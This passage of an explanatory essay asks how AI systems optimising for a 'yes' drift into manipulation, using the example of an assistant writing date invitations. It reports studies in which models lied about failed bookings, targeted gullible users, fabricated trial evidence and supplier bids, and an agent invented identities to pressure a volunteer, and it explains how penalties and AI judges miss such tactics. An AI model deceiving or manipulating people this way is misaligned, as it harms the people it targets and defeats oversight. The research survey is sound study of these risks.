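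In the first task, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square and won a cent whenever they saw a smiley face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to make people choose one target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The network had learned from 484 people. When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

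The adversary did this by controlling which rewards people found. It first placed several on the target square. Once a person had settled on that square, it assigned rewards to the other one, where the person was unlikely to look. If the person strayed, it briefly placed rewards on the target square more often. Some people tended to switch back after trying the other square without success, and the adversary learned to place a reward on that other square just after they had left it.

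These tactics depended on a good model of the learner being influenced. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards. This adversary got Q-learning to choose the target option 73% of the time, but got the simulated humans to choose it only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on human data got Q-learning to choose it 55% of the time. If Nadia reacts differently from the people in a system's data, tactics that work on them may have little effect on her.

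The second task tested self-control. People had to press the space bar when they saw one shape, which appeared in 90% of 350 trials, and hold back when they saw another. The adversary chose which trials showed the rare shape. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary had learned from other people's data that attention slips over time, so it put more of the rare shapes towards the end. Two extra errors in 350 trials is a small effect, but the adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about how the individual was doing.

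The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could send some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever the person sent, and the adversary chose how much to send back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of the adversary to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. It made generous repayments at first, which encouraged people to send more, then cut them sharply and sent back nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a player that made random repayments. It learned to build trust and then exploit it because that strategy earned the highest score, without anyone programming it to do so.

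Another version learned to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. With 155 people, it left a smaller gap than either random repayments or the selfish version. Like the selfish version, it made high repayments early on to build trust, but it later repaid people in proportion to what they sent. People might have had trouble telling the two versions apart in the opening rounds. Nadia would likewise have trouble telling whether a suitor who is very attentive for the first few weeks is fair or selfish.

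In all three tasks, the adversary dealt directly with its target and influenced people through rewards and timing, without writing any messages. Rob controls some things that Nadia may find rewarding, such as how quickly he replies and how warm he is, but he can't control the rest of her day. She will also make far fewer choices about him than the 100 that people made in the first task.

Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the adversaries exploited something like a general form of the traditional cognitive biases. They left the connection to particular biases for later research, so their experiments don't show a system finding and using someone's loss aversion.

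### What has followed

The task with the two squares comes from *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019), which announced a competition to find the best way of influencing people's choices. Dan and Loewenstein wanted to know whether mathematical models of choice would do better than general psychological principles. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) published the results in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, and Loewenstein summarises them in *Towards Choice Engineering* as a win for the mathematical models.

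One team in the competition, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), reports a different result in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They report that their algorithm, which they built by hand from psychological principles, beat every other entry. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, and those who faced this team's algorithm chose the target option 69.8% of the time. The algorithm could respond to each choice a person made, while the rival in the team's main comparison had fixed its rewards in advance, so the two papers may cover different contests.

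The algorithm exploits people's attraction to patterns. It places rewards on the target option at regular intervals, which slowly get longer. If a person tries the other option, the pattern stops until they return. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also rely on people's tendency to test a hunch by looking for confirmation. Someone who thinks they have spotted the pattern stays to see whether the next reward arrives on time, while the algorithm puts rewards on the other option, where the person won't find them.

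This partly fills the gap that Dezfouli and colleagues left, because it connects successful steering to named tendencies. It also reached almost the same figure as their neural network, under the same rule of 25 rewards for each option, without first learning from hundreds of people. A persuader who already knows a strong and widespread tendency may not need machine learning to exploit it.

The people it steered lost money, since those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average and the others found 24.6. But results from such a controlled task may not carry over to ordinary life. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues themselves cite a meta-analysis in which *nudges*, small changes in how a choice is presented, had an average effect close to zero after correction for publication bias.

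*Learning to Lie* (2025) gave 25 human teams an AI assistant that behaved normally for 10 rounds and then secretly tried to damage their decisions for 15. For 13 of the teams, it chose its attacks using a model of human behaviour learned from data, and their scores fell significantly below what the first 10 rounds had predicted. For the other 12, it used a model based on a psychological theory, and the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The learned model did better here, but Shani-Narkiss and colleagues did very well with ideas from psychology. Both attacks had the advantage of 10 earlier rounds in which the assistant could earn the team's trust.

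### Beating a predictable opponent

All these systems need to know whether an attempt worked. In *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, Blum and Dutz (2024) prove that a player doesn't need this information against some biased opponents. They consider repeated games like rock-paper-scissors, in which one player wins what the other loses and every move beats at least one move and loses to at least one other. The player sees only the opponent's moves, without knowing which moves beat which or who won each round. The opponent knows the rules but follows a biased strategy.

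The simplest opponent always plays whatever would have beaten your last move. If you play rock, then paper, then scissors, then anything, the opponent responds to rock with paper, to paper with scissors and to scissors with rock, each one round late. From these responses you learn what beats each move and what the opponent will do next, so you can win every round from the fifth onwards.

Another opponent commits the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that an outcome that hasn't happened for a while is due, and so prepares for whichever move you have played least. With three moves to choose from, you need eight rounds to learn and prepare. You can then win every round by repeating one move, because the opponent keeps preparing for a different one.

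Blum and Dutz also show that predicting an opponent's moves isn't enough to win. They describe a player in a six-move game who predicts every move correctly but never wins a round, because the player is wrong about which moves beat which. Similarly, Rob's system might correctly predict that Nadia will hesitate when he suggests Friday, but fail to identify what would change her mind.

The proofs cover only opponents who follow a fixed rule with no randomness, and the player must know the opponent's bias or at least have a list of possible biases. Even a list may not be enough. One opponent might always play the best response to the player's last move, and another the worst. A player who doesn't know the rules of the game can't always tell them apart, and a move that beats one may lose to the other. Blum and Dutz mention loss aversion as an example of a bias, but none of the opponents they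 analyse is loss-averse.

A date also isn't a game in which one person must lose, and Nadia doesn't follow a fixed rule. But even a completely predictable opponent can be impossible to exploit. Blum and Dutz point out that someone who plays the same move every time reveals nothing about what would beat it. If Nadia answered every invitation with "Let me check my diary," she would probably reveal about as little about what would persuade her.

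## Why pursuing a goal can produce manipulation nobody asked for

Rob asked for a date, and he would probably be embarrassed to find a lie in the messages his system wrote. But his request only gives the system a way to rank messages by how likely they are to work. It picks the message m with the highest value of

P(yes | m)

which is the probability that Nadia says yes after reading m. A yes counts the same whether she likes the idea or feels cornered.

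Suppose an honest invitation to an exhibition gets a yes 30% of the time. Mild pressure ("Please don't let me down again") raises that to 36%, and a false claim that the exhibition closes this weekend raises it to 41%. A system whose only objective is to get a yes will pick the false deadline, even though nobody told it to lie. If everyone who would have accepted the honest invitation also accepts the false one, 11 of every 41 people who say yes do so only because of the lie.

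The developer can change the ranking by subtracting a penalty from the score of any message that breaks a rule. The false deadline scores 0.11 higher than the honest invitation, so a penalty above 0.11 ranks the false deadline below the invitation. But the rule has to cover pressure as well as lies, as the table shows for a penalty of 0.12.

| Message | No penalty | Penalty for lies | Penalty for lies and pressure |
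|---|---|---|---|
| Honest invitation | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mild pressure | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| False deadline | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

If the developer penalises only lies, the system switches to pressure.

A fixed penalty also gives the least protection to the people who are easiest to deceive. If the false deadline worked on someone 60% of the time, the penalty would have to be above 0.30 to deter the system. A developer who thinks the system should never invent a deadline would do better to rule such messages out than to penalize them.

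Either way, something has to detect the lie. The penalty has to be above 0.22 if a checker catches half of the false deadlines, and above 1.1, which is more than a certain yes is worth, if it catches one in ten. A checker that reads "it closes this weekend" may be unable to tell whether that's true. Nadia may find out in March that it was false, but she has no way to report it to the system. The company that runs the system sets the penalty, and Rob is its customer.

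Training that rewards results can make manipulation a habit, which a model then carries into later conversations. This can happen even though developers train real language models to be honest, and the models don't calculate the probability of a yes for every possible message. A model can also choose a deceptive step during a task because it seems to help, even if nobody trained the model to persuade. A covert goal that a developer writes into the prompt is different, because the developer asked for it.

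### Training on users' approval

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, trained the chatbot to produce more like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down, and started again with the new version.

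In one setting, the user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating if the chatbot admits it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea. In other settings, it learned to encourage harmful habits and to agree with extreme political views. It started as a safety-trained model that rarely did most of these things, and it changed after only a few rounds of training.

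At first, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. This isn't realistic, so the researchers changed the therapy-style conversations until only 2% of users approved when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background information. It encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else suitable advice. In the main version, the background information hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint.

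Treating the two groups differently scores best because it gets the approval of all users. A chatbot that encourages everyone loses the approval of 98 users in every hundred, and one that encourages nobody loses the approval of the other two. Williams and colleagues didn't give the chatbot a persuasion profile or a list of biases, and it learned to do this from the ratings alone.

Selective behaviour is also hard to detect. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for toxic language and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear), and the chatbot that targeted the 2% did no worse than the original model.

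The researchers also tried to prevent the harm by mixing in examples from ordinary safety training, which in some runs made up three quarters of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. They also had another model discard harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking. The other model often didn't flag this as harmful. Rob's system makes the same switch from lying to steering when the penalty covers only lies.

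When the researchers had one trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that this text may not reflect how the chatbot reached its answer. Asking Rob's system whether a message is in Nadia's interest would therefore be a poor safeguard.

These experiments show what training can do if exploitable users exist, but not how many real users are exploitable, because the researchers wrote the instructions that determined what the simulated users liked. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model after adding ratings from real users, ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, to the training score. The model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that its changes had weakened the main part of the score, "which had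 been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had made several changes at once, each of which had looked beneficial alone, so the ratings may be only part of the cause.

In both cases, the user was the target and gave the rating.

### Competing for customers and voters

A sales pitch is closer to Rob's case, because the system writes for one person and tries to influence another. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Each model wrote two versions of every text, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version most readers preferred. In a variant, they also trained it to predict what the readers thought of both versions.

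The table gives the results for that variant. The first column of figures shows how far the trained model's win rate against the original rose above 50%. The other two show how often another AI model found false or misleading content in the texts.

| Task and model | Rise in share of wins | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
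| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The researchers had told the models to stay truthful, yet misleading content increased in five of the six rows of results. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

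El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which make the changes sound larger. The 189% rise in disinformation on social media means that about three more posts in every hundred contained disinformation. In their abstract, they also pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but their tables show that the two figures come from different training methods.

It's also unclear whether the false claims won customers. Qwen's pitches became more misleading while its share of wins hardly moved, and Llama's social media posts won more often while becoming more accurate. When El and Zou showed pairs of pitches to real people, the participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), so its advantage wasn't confined to simulated customers. But only 2.6% of that model's pitches were misleading, too few to account for most of the improvement.

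El and Zou's economic argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The company gets the extra sales, while most of the harm from the deception falls on the public. If false deadlines get more dates, a dating company that forbids its assistant to use them may lose subscribers to one that doesn't. Those subscribers might never know why the other company's assistant worked better, and the people who received its messages weren't customers.

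### Training a model to persuade

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to persuade and counted their lies. The cases came from records of criminal trials in London between 1674 and 1913. One model, the prosecutor, had three turns to persuade another, the juror, to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when the prosecutor made something up.

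The prosecutor's score was the change in the juror's stated probability of convicting, plus a small bonus for using the right format. With a sceptical juror who started at 10%, the smaller of the two main models raised that probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained prosecutor used false information in 73% of cases with a neutral juror and in nearly all cases with a sceptical one. If that pattern holds elsewhere, people who are reluctant to agree would hear the most lies.

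The behavior also carried over to tasks outside the training. Wei and colleagues tested the prosecutor models in two settings from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025). In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to come to a house viewing, much like Rob's request. The models trained on murder and theft trials also invented more claims about houses.

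Wei and colleagues then added a penalty like the one in Rob's example. An AI judge checked each conversation for 11 tactics, such as threats, false promises and misrepresentation, and each tactic it found lowered the prosecutor's reward by 0.3. A tactic therefore had to move the juror by more than 30 percentage points to be worth using. After 200 rounds of training, the smaller model used 57% fewer of these tactics than at the start. Its effect on the juror still grew by 27%, compared with about 75% in the original training without a penalty. The best results came from first training the model on honest examples written by a stronger model, which cut the tactics by 72%.

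A penalty of 0.3 would easily have stopped Rob's system from using the false deadline. In the trial experiment, many tactics persisted despite that penalty, and distortions of the evidence were harder to remove than coercion. Some of the remaining tactics may have moved the juror by more than 30 points, or the judge may have failed to detect them. The judge and juror were the same model, so a distortion that misled one could easily have misled the other.

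The choice of the 11 tactics also matters, because Wei and colleagues count anchoring as an acceptable strategy. Anchoring was among the strategies most closely associated with a change in the juror's belief, and a system trained under this penalty could use it without being penalized.

When Wei and colleagues described the forbidden tactics in the prompt but still scored the model only on the change in belief, it soon went back to using them. It sometimes did so even when its written reasoning correctly identified the tactics as prohibited.

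Some of the fabrications may not have been deliberate. The researchers asked the model whether claims the prosecutor had invented were true. It accepted more of them while playing the prosecutor than when asked the question on its own, and training made it worse at recognising them. In a separate experiment, they trained the model to spot fabrications. It became almost perfect at this but used about as many forbidden tactics as before. A system that writes "it closes this weekend" may not recognise that the claim is false, and one that could recognise the lie might send it anyway.

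### Simulated people and real people

Most of this evidence comes from models influencing other models. A simulated juror might be persuaded by phrases that would only annoy a human juror. According to *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), simulated targets can be unrealistically compliant, or stubborn for no clear reason. The paper also notes that a final yes or no doesn't show whether the persuader understood the target's concerns or got lucky, so training on that result can reward the wrong thing.

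Training a model to persuade a single simulated person could also teach it tricks that work on nobody else. Cheng and You (2025) found some evidence against this in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. They trained a small model to persuade one other model, and it also became better at persuading two models it hadn't trained with. They found that it had learned to include more information, which suggests that training for persuasion doesn't have to produce manipulation. But all the targets were language models, which may share weaknesses that people don't have.

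The best test on real people is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in which nearly 77,000 British adults talked to chatbots about politics. In one part of the study, the system chose from at least 12 possible replies and sent the one that a second model predicted would shift the person's opinion most. With open models, this made the conversations 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, even though nobody had rewarded inaccuracy. With commercial models that already had extensive training, the average gain in persuasion was only about 0.6 points.

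When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of factual claims mattered much more, and the methods that produced the most claims also tended to produce more errors. In the simulated trials, by contrast, false information was among the tactics most closely associated with success. But the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of how persuasive a well-chosen lie can be. People can also look up a claim about taxes more easily than they can find out whether Rob really has only one spare ticket.

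Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on the judgements of real people could lead models to mislead those evaluators about whether an answer was correct. So it's reasonable to expect that training a model to get a yes will make it less honest with real people too. But nobody in these experiments was deciding whether to go on a date, and the size of the effect in simulations is a poor guide to its size with real people.

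### When the target finds out too late

A platform can also manipulate people through its choice of what to offer them, without sending any false messages. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a platform that knows when its users will misjudge a product. Each product is good or bad, and users learn which by trying it. A bad product eventually produces bad news, such as a fault, but if it is *glossy*, something attractive hides its defects for a while. Before the platform has much data, neither side knows which products are glossy. Once it has enough, the platform knows which ones start out glossy, and users don't realise that it knows.

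Suppose a good product is worth $1 a day and a bad one is worth nothing. Out of every four products, two are good, one is bad and glossy, and one is bad and not glossy. Someone who can't tell them apart will pay 50 cents a day, because half of them are good. In the model, the platform always charges what the user thinks the product is worth.

If the gloss never wears off, the glossy product never produces bad news, so the user gradually rules out having a bad product without gloss. Two of the three remaining possibilities are good products, so the user comes to think there is a two-thirds chance of having a good one and pays 67 cents a day for something worthless. The platform earns more from the glossy product because a product without gloss would have a one-third chance of being bad, and bad news would then end the sales.

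If the gloss wears off quickly, bad news about the glossy product will arrive soon, so the platform earns more by steering the user towards products that aren't glossy, which are good two-thirds of the time. The platform profits from its extra knowledge whether or not the gloss lasts, but Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this knowledge helps users when gloss is short-lived and harms them when it lasts.

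Offering more products can make things worse. In this example, the chance that at least one product is glossy is 44% with two products and 94% with ten. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that adding another product lowers users' welfare when gloss lasts, users start with similar opinions of every product, and there are already enough products.

These results describe an idealised platform and depend on users not suspecting manipulation. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if users treated any offer other than their own favourite as a sign of manipulation, the platform might be unable to use what it knows. Users in the model also never directly observe what a product was worth to them, whereas Nadia would usually know whether she had enjoyed an evening.

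But she would find out only afterwards. If Rob's system is scored when she says yes, nothing she discovers later will affect that score. A developer could instead score the system on whether Nadia wants to see Rob again. A false deadline would then be less useful, because getting her to the exhibition would no longer be enough. But the way a company makes money can bring the problem back, as with companion apps that profit from keeping their users.

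### Manipulation chosen during a task

An ordinary assistant that was never trained to get people dates could still choose to deceive someone because an honest approach isn't working. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar choice in a simulated vending machine business, where Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids and finished the year with a record average balance of $11,182.

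Something similar happened to real people in July 2026, when AISI was testing whether AI agents could solve a difficult computer security problem. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to pressure a volunteer into approving a harmful change to a piece of software. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concludes that the deception was a by-product of the agent's attempts to complete the task.

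The test conditions made this more likely. AISI had given the agents access to the internet and switched off filters that developers use to prevent misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the problem without going beyond the intended task. But the mistake doesn't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Of the 19 actions it identified, 17 came from one model, so they are weak evidence of how other models would behave.

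The volunteer's position was closer to Nadia's than that of most people in these studies. Like her, the volunteer wasn't using the system and hadn't agreed to take part in a test, but could keep the agent from reaching its goal. The agent had no personal request from a user like Rob, though. The volunteer was also reviewing a software change, which involves looking for problems, while Nadia would be reading a text from someone she had met through friends.

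It's hard to sharply separate deception that a model produces during a task from a habit it learned in training. Training agents to complete difficult tasks may reward them for continuing after honest methods have failed. The distinction still matters for fixing the problem. If a dating platform's training rewards false deadlines, the platform can change what it rewards. Rob can't retrain his assistant, but he can tell it not to lie to Nadia, and he can read each message before he sends it.

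## How manipulation differs from honest persuasion

Even if Rob tells his assistant not to lie to Nadia, it can still write her a message that is true but unfair. To judge a draft, he needs some idea of what counts as manipulation besides lying.

So far, manipulation has meant influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. This definition is too narrow if "bypasses" means that no reasoning takes place at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that hypnosis and subliminal advertising would then qualify if they worked as well as people imagine, but guilt trips and nagging would not. Counting any influence that isn't an argument would make the definition too broad, since it would include dressing up for a date.

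Philosophers and legal scholars have looked for something in between. They mostly write about one person influencing another, or a company influencing its users, so their accounts need some adapting to cover an AI system that tries to persuade a target on a user's behalf.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. A persuader openly offers reasons or incentives. Someone who coerces you leaves you only one acceptable option, but you know what is happening. A manipulator influences you without your knowledge, usually by exploiting a weakness such as a cognitive bias.

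They illustrate this with two versions of a story in which you love martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, your friends parade martinis in front of you until you give in. Your friends haven't manipulated you, because you knew what they were doing and could take it into account. In the second, your friends hear that you are planning an evening of drinking and post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You decide to stay sober, which you agree is the better choice. Your friends have still manipulated you, because you didn't know they were trying to change your mind.

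The obvious counterexample is manipulation that everyone can see. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) repeats a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Susser and colleagues would reply that if Janice couldn't resist, her father coerced her, and if she could, she simply acted on a bad reason. Their reply is consistent, but "coerced" is a strong word for what he did, and "a bad reason" leaves out that he deliberately gave her that reason.

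Knowing about an influence may also give people little protection from it. Aboshi, Thomas and Moshfeghi (2025), in *The ethics of psychological manipulation in adversarial conversational AI*, describe a "recognition-behaviour gap", in which people notice a chatbot's manipulative strategies but still fail to protect themselves. If this gap is common, manipulation can't be wrong only because it is hidden.

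Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, then whether Rob manipulates Nadia depends on whether she sees through him, which makes it sound as if she were responsible for spotting the trick. Susser and colleagues partly avoid this problem by focusing on manipulative *practices*, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation even if they sometimes fail.

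AI researchers still use this account. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as an AI system covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from the user. Read literally, this definition doesn't cover Nadia, because she isn't the user.

### Faulty mental states

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. By his standards, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Manipulation doesn't have to be hidden on this account, so it can include a guilt trip that everyone recognises.

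Philosophers disagree about whose standards count. In Noggle's original version, the manipulator's do. Janice's father believes that she *ought* to feel extremely guilty, so by his own standards he is only correcting her. Barnhill and others prefer objective standards, by which he can be manipulating her while sincerely believing he isn't. Noggle's approach, which Werner (2024) calls influencer-centred in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, is hard to apply to AI because it is unclear whether a system that ranks messages by their chance of success has any view about how guilty Nadia ought to feel.

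The best counterexample is pressure that doesn't cause a mistake. Someone who gives in to the tenth request may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions and just want some peace. In 2025, Noggle replied that pressure works through a different kind of mistake, weakness of will, in which people choose what they themselves judge to be worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this reply will convince people. It doesn't seem to fit every case, because if Rob keeps asking, Nadia may sensibly decide that one coffee is less trouble than another month of messages.

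### Too little reflection

*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2016) calls a statement or action manipulative if it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) instead describes manipulation as influence that doesn't respect this capacity, and accepts that no single definition covers every case. This account suits cognitive biases well because many of them affect a choice before the person has thought about it.

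But people often respond well without deliberating. If Rob makes Nadia laugh, she may like him more without weighing anything up, and he has done nothing wrong. Barnhill (2016) raises this kind of problem in a commentary on Sunstein's article and discusses responses that are properly non-deliberative.

Sunstein defines manipulation as influence that does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. The word "sufficiently" may keep jokes from counting as manipulation, since a joke may not need to engage much reflection. Susser and colleagues object that this makes the definition depend on a value judgement. Sunstein thinks hidden manipulation could be justified to stop a kidnapping. But if it is justified, it presumably engaged the kidnapper's capacity for reflection as much as it needed to, so by Sunstein's definition it was not manipulation. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and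 Dignity*, Sunstein (2016) replies to critics in general by separating what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might be justified. That helps with the kidnapping case only if someone can say how much reflection is sufficient without first deciding what is justified.

### Careless influence

On Klenk's own account, you manipulate someone if you aim to get them to do, think or feel something and don't care whether your method reveals any reasons they may have for doing so. A rough test is whether you would have used the same method even if it had revealed no such reasons. Janice's father seems manipulative by this test, since he would probably have talked about his fear whether or not it told her anything about New York. The influence can be open or hidden, and it counts as manipulative even if the target ignores it.

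Under this definition, parents who distract a toddler would be manipulating, as would most advertisers and probably a man who wears his best shirt on a date. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. That answers the objection, but it makes the word less useful to Rob, because learning that a draft is manipulative in this sense doesn't tell him whether to delete it.

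### Four messages about a date

Suppose Rob wants to take Nadia to an exhibition, and consider four messages.

- Honest deadline: "The exhibition closes on Sunday. Want to go on Saturday?" This is true, and the message mentions it because she needs to know.
- False deadline: the wording is the same, but the exhibition runs until March.
- Guilt: "I suppose I'm not worth an hour of your time."
- Targeted deadline: the wording is the same as in the honest deadline, and the exhibition does close on Sunday. But the system mentions this only because it predicts that Nadia responds to scarcity.

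None of these philosophers and legal scholars discusses these messages, so the table applies their definitions for them.

| Message | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Too little reflection | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest deadline | No | No | No | No |
| False deadline | Yes | Yes | A deception, perhaps not manipulation | Yes |
| Guilt | No, if she recognises it | Yes, if the guilt is undeserved | Probably | Yes |
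| Targeted deadline | Probably | Only if she gives it too much weight | Unclear | Yes |

The false deadline is the easiest to condemn because it is a lie. Sunstein's entry differs because he wants his definition to separate manipulation from deception, and Nadia could reflect carefully on a false date.

The accounts give different results for the guilt message. Nadia can probably see exactly what Rob is doing, so his influence isn't hidden. Whether the message produces a faulty emotion depends on their history. If she has stood him up twice, some guilt may be appropriate, though perhaps less than the message is meant to cause.

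The targeted deadline is the hard case because it has the same wording as the honest one and differs only in why the system chose it.

When Uber drivers tried to log off, the app might tell them they were $10 short of some arbitrary earnings figure. Susser and colleagues don't think this was manipulative, because the message was neither hidden nor closely targeted. But they would worry if the app secretly timed such messages for when a driver had bills coming due. They also think true information can be used to manipulate people. For example, Minnesota told its citizens that 90% of them paid their taxes. They consider this plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state put it, because the message's purpose may have been hidden.

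Sunstein objects that it is hard to say what has to be in the open. A graphic warning on a cigarette packet doesn't explain the psychology that makes it work. Susser and colleagues answer that people can roughly guess why the warning is there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the warnings to get smokers to drink instead. Nadia can easily guess that Rob wants her to come, but she probably won't guess that software has searched her messages for a weakness and chosen its words to suit it.

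On Noggle's account, much depends on how Nadia reacts to the deadline. A closing date deserves some attention, and she makes no mistake by giving it the right amount. If the system expects her to give it too much and she does, her attention doesn't meet Noggle's standard. But such predictions are often little better than chance, and Nadia may well read the message as just a date. Klenk would still count the message as manipulative, since the system would have chosen the deadline whether or not it gave her a reason to go.

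True statements can also manipulate, so banning false ones doesn't solve this. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real crashes. Similarly, suppose the exhibition moves next week to a museum near Nadia's home. "It closes on Sunday" is still true of the present venue, but it suggests that she will lose her chance to see it. A system that filters only for truth would leave the deadline in, while one that also took account of Nadia's reasons would drop it or mention the move.

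The targeted deadline is manipulative, but only mildly. It gives Nadia a true and possibly useful fact, though she doesn't know why she got it. A friend who knows that she puts things off might also use that knowledge and remind her of a closing date, and she might be grateful. But the friend would stop if she were exhausted and better off at home, whereas a system designed only to get a yes would continue.

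Rob doesn't have to decide which definition is right. In a 2025 book described in the encyclopedia, Shlomo Cohen argues that no set of conditions picks out every case of manipulation. In his view, influences resemble the clearest cases to varying degrees, for example by exploiting a weakness or having effects the target doesn't want. Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is more useful to find the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is a problem. Rob can then correct the false date, delete the appeal to guilt, and find out why his system proposed mentioning Sunday.

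### The objection that every message has a frame

Defenders of nudges point out that people often can't avoid framing a choice. A surgeon can say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die, and if she says both, one has to come first. Rob also has to emphasise something in his invitation. If every message has a frame, it may seem unfair to blame him for picking the one that works.

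The fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't make every deliberate use of it acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a man riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

This is a good reply, but it leaves Rob with a problem. The man on the subway could have stood still and let the accidental bumps happen, but Rob can't write an invitation without choosing his words deliberately. We therefore have to ask what his purpose is in choosing them.

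Under prospect theory, if Nadia's loss-aversion coefficient is 2.25, the wording determines whether she goes on the date whenever it is worth between about 0.4 and 2.5 times as much to her as a quiet evening. If the date is worth twice as much, she stays home under the gain frame but goes under the loss frame, which gives her the better evening. If it is worth half as much, the loss frame still gets her to go, and she has the worse evening. So appealing to a bias doesn't always harm the target. Susser and colleagues also think that most of the nudges Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler recommend correct people's weaknesses instead of exploiting them. But Rob's system has no information about what either evening is worth to Nadia, and if its only goal is a yes, it will send the loss frame in both cases.

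A frame chosen for clarity makes the options easier to compare. A surgeon can say that out of every 100 patients, 90 survive and 10 die. Rob can write to Nadia, "The band's playing in the garden on Friday, and they're back in May if you'd rather have a quiet one." A frame chosen to keep someone from reflecting works only if they don't make the comparison. If an AI system leaves out May because mentioning it would make Nadia less likely to accept for Friday, it is relying on her not to think of the later date.

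An invitation doesn't have to include the case against accepting it, since nobody expects it to. Rob can write warmly about Friday as long as the message would still work if Nadia thought about her other options.

### Whose intention counts

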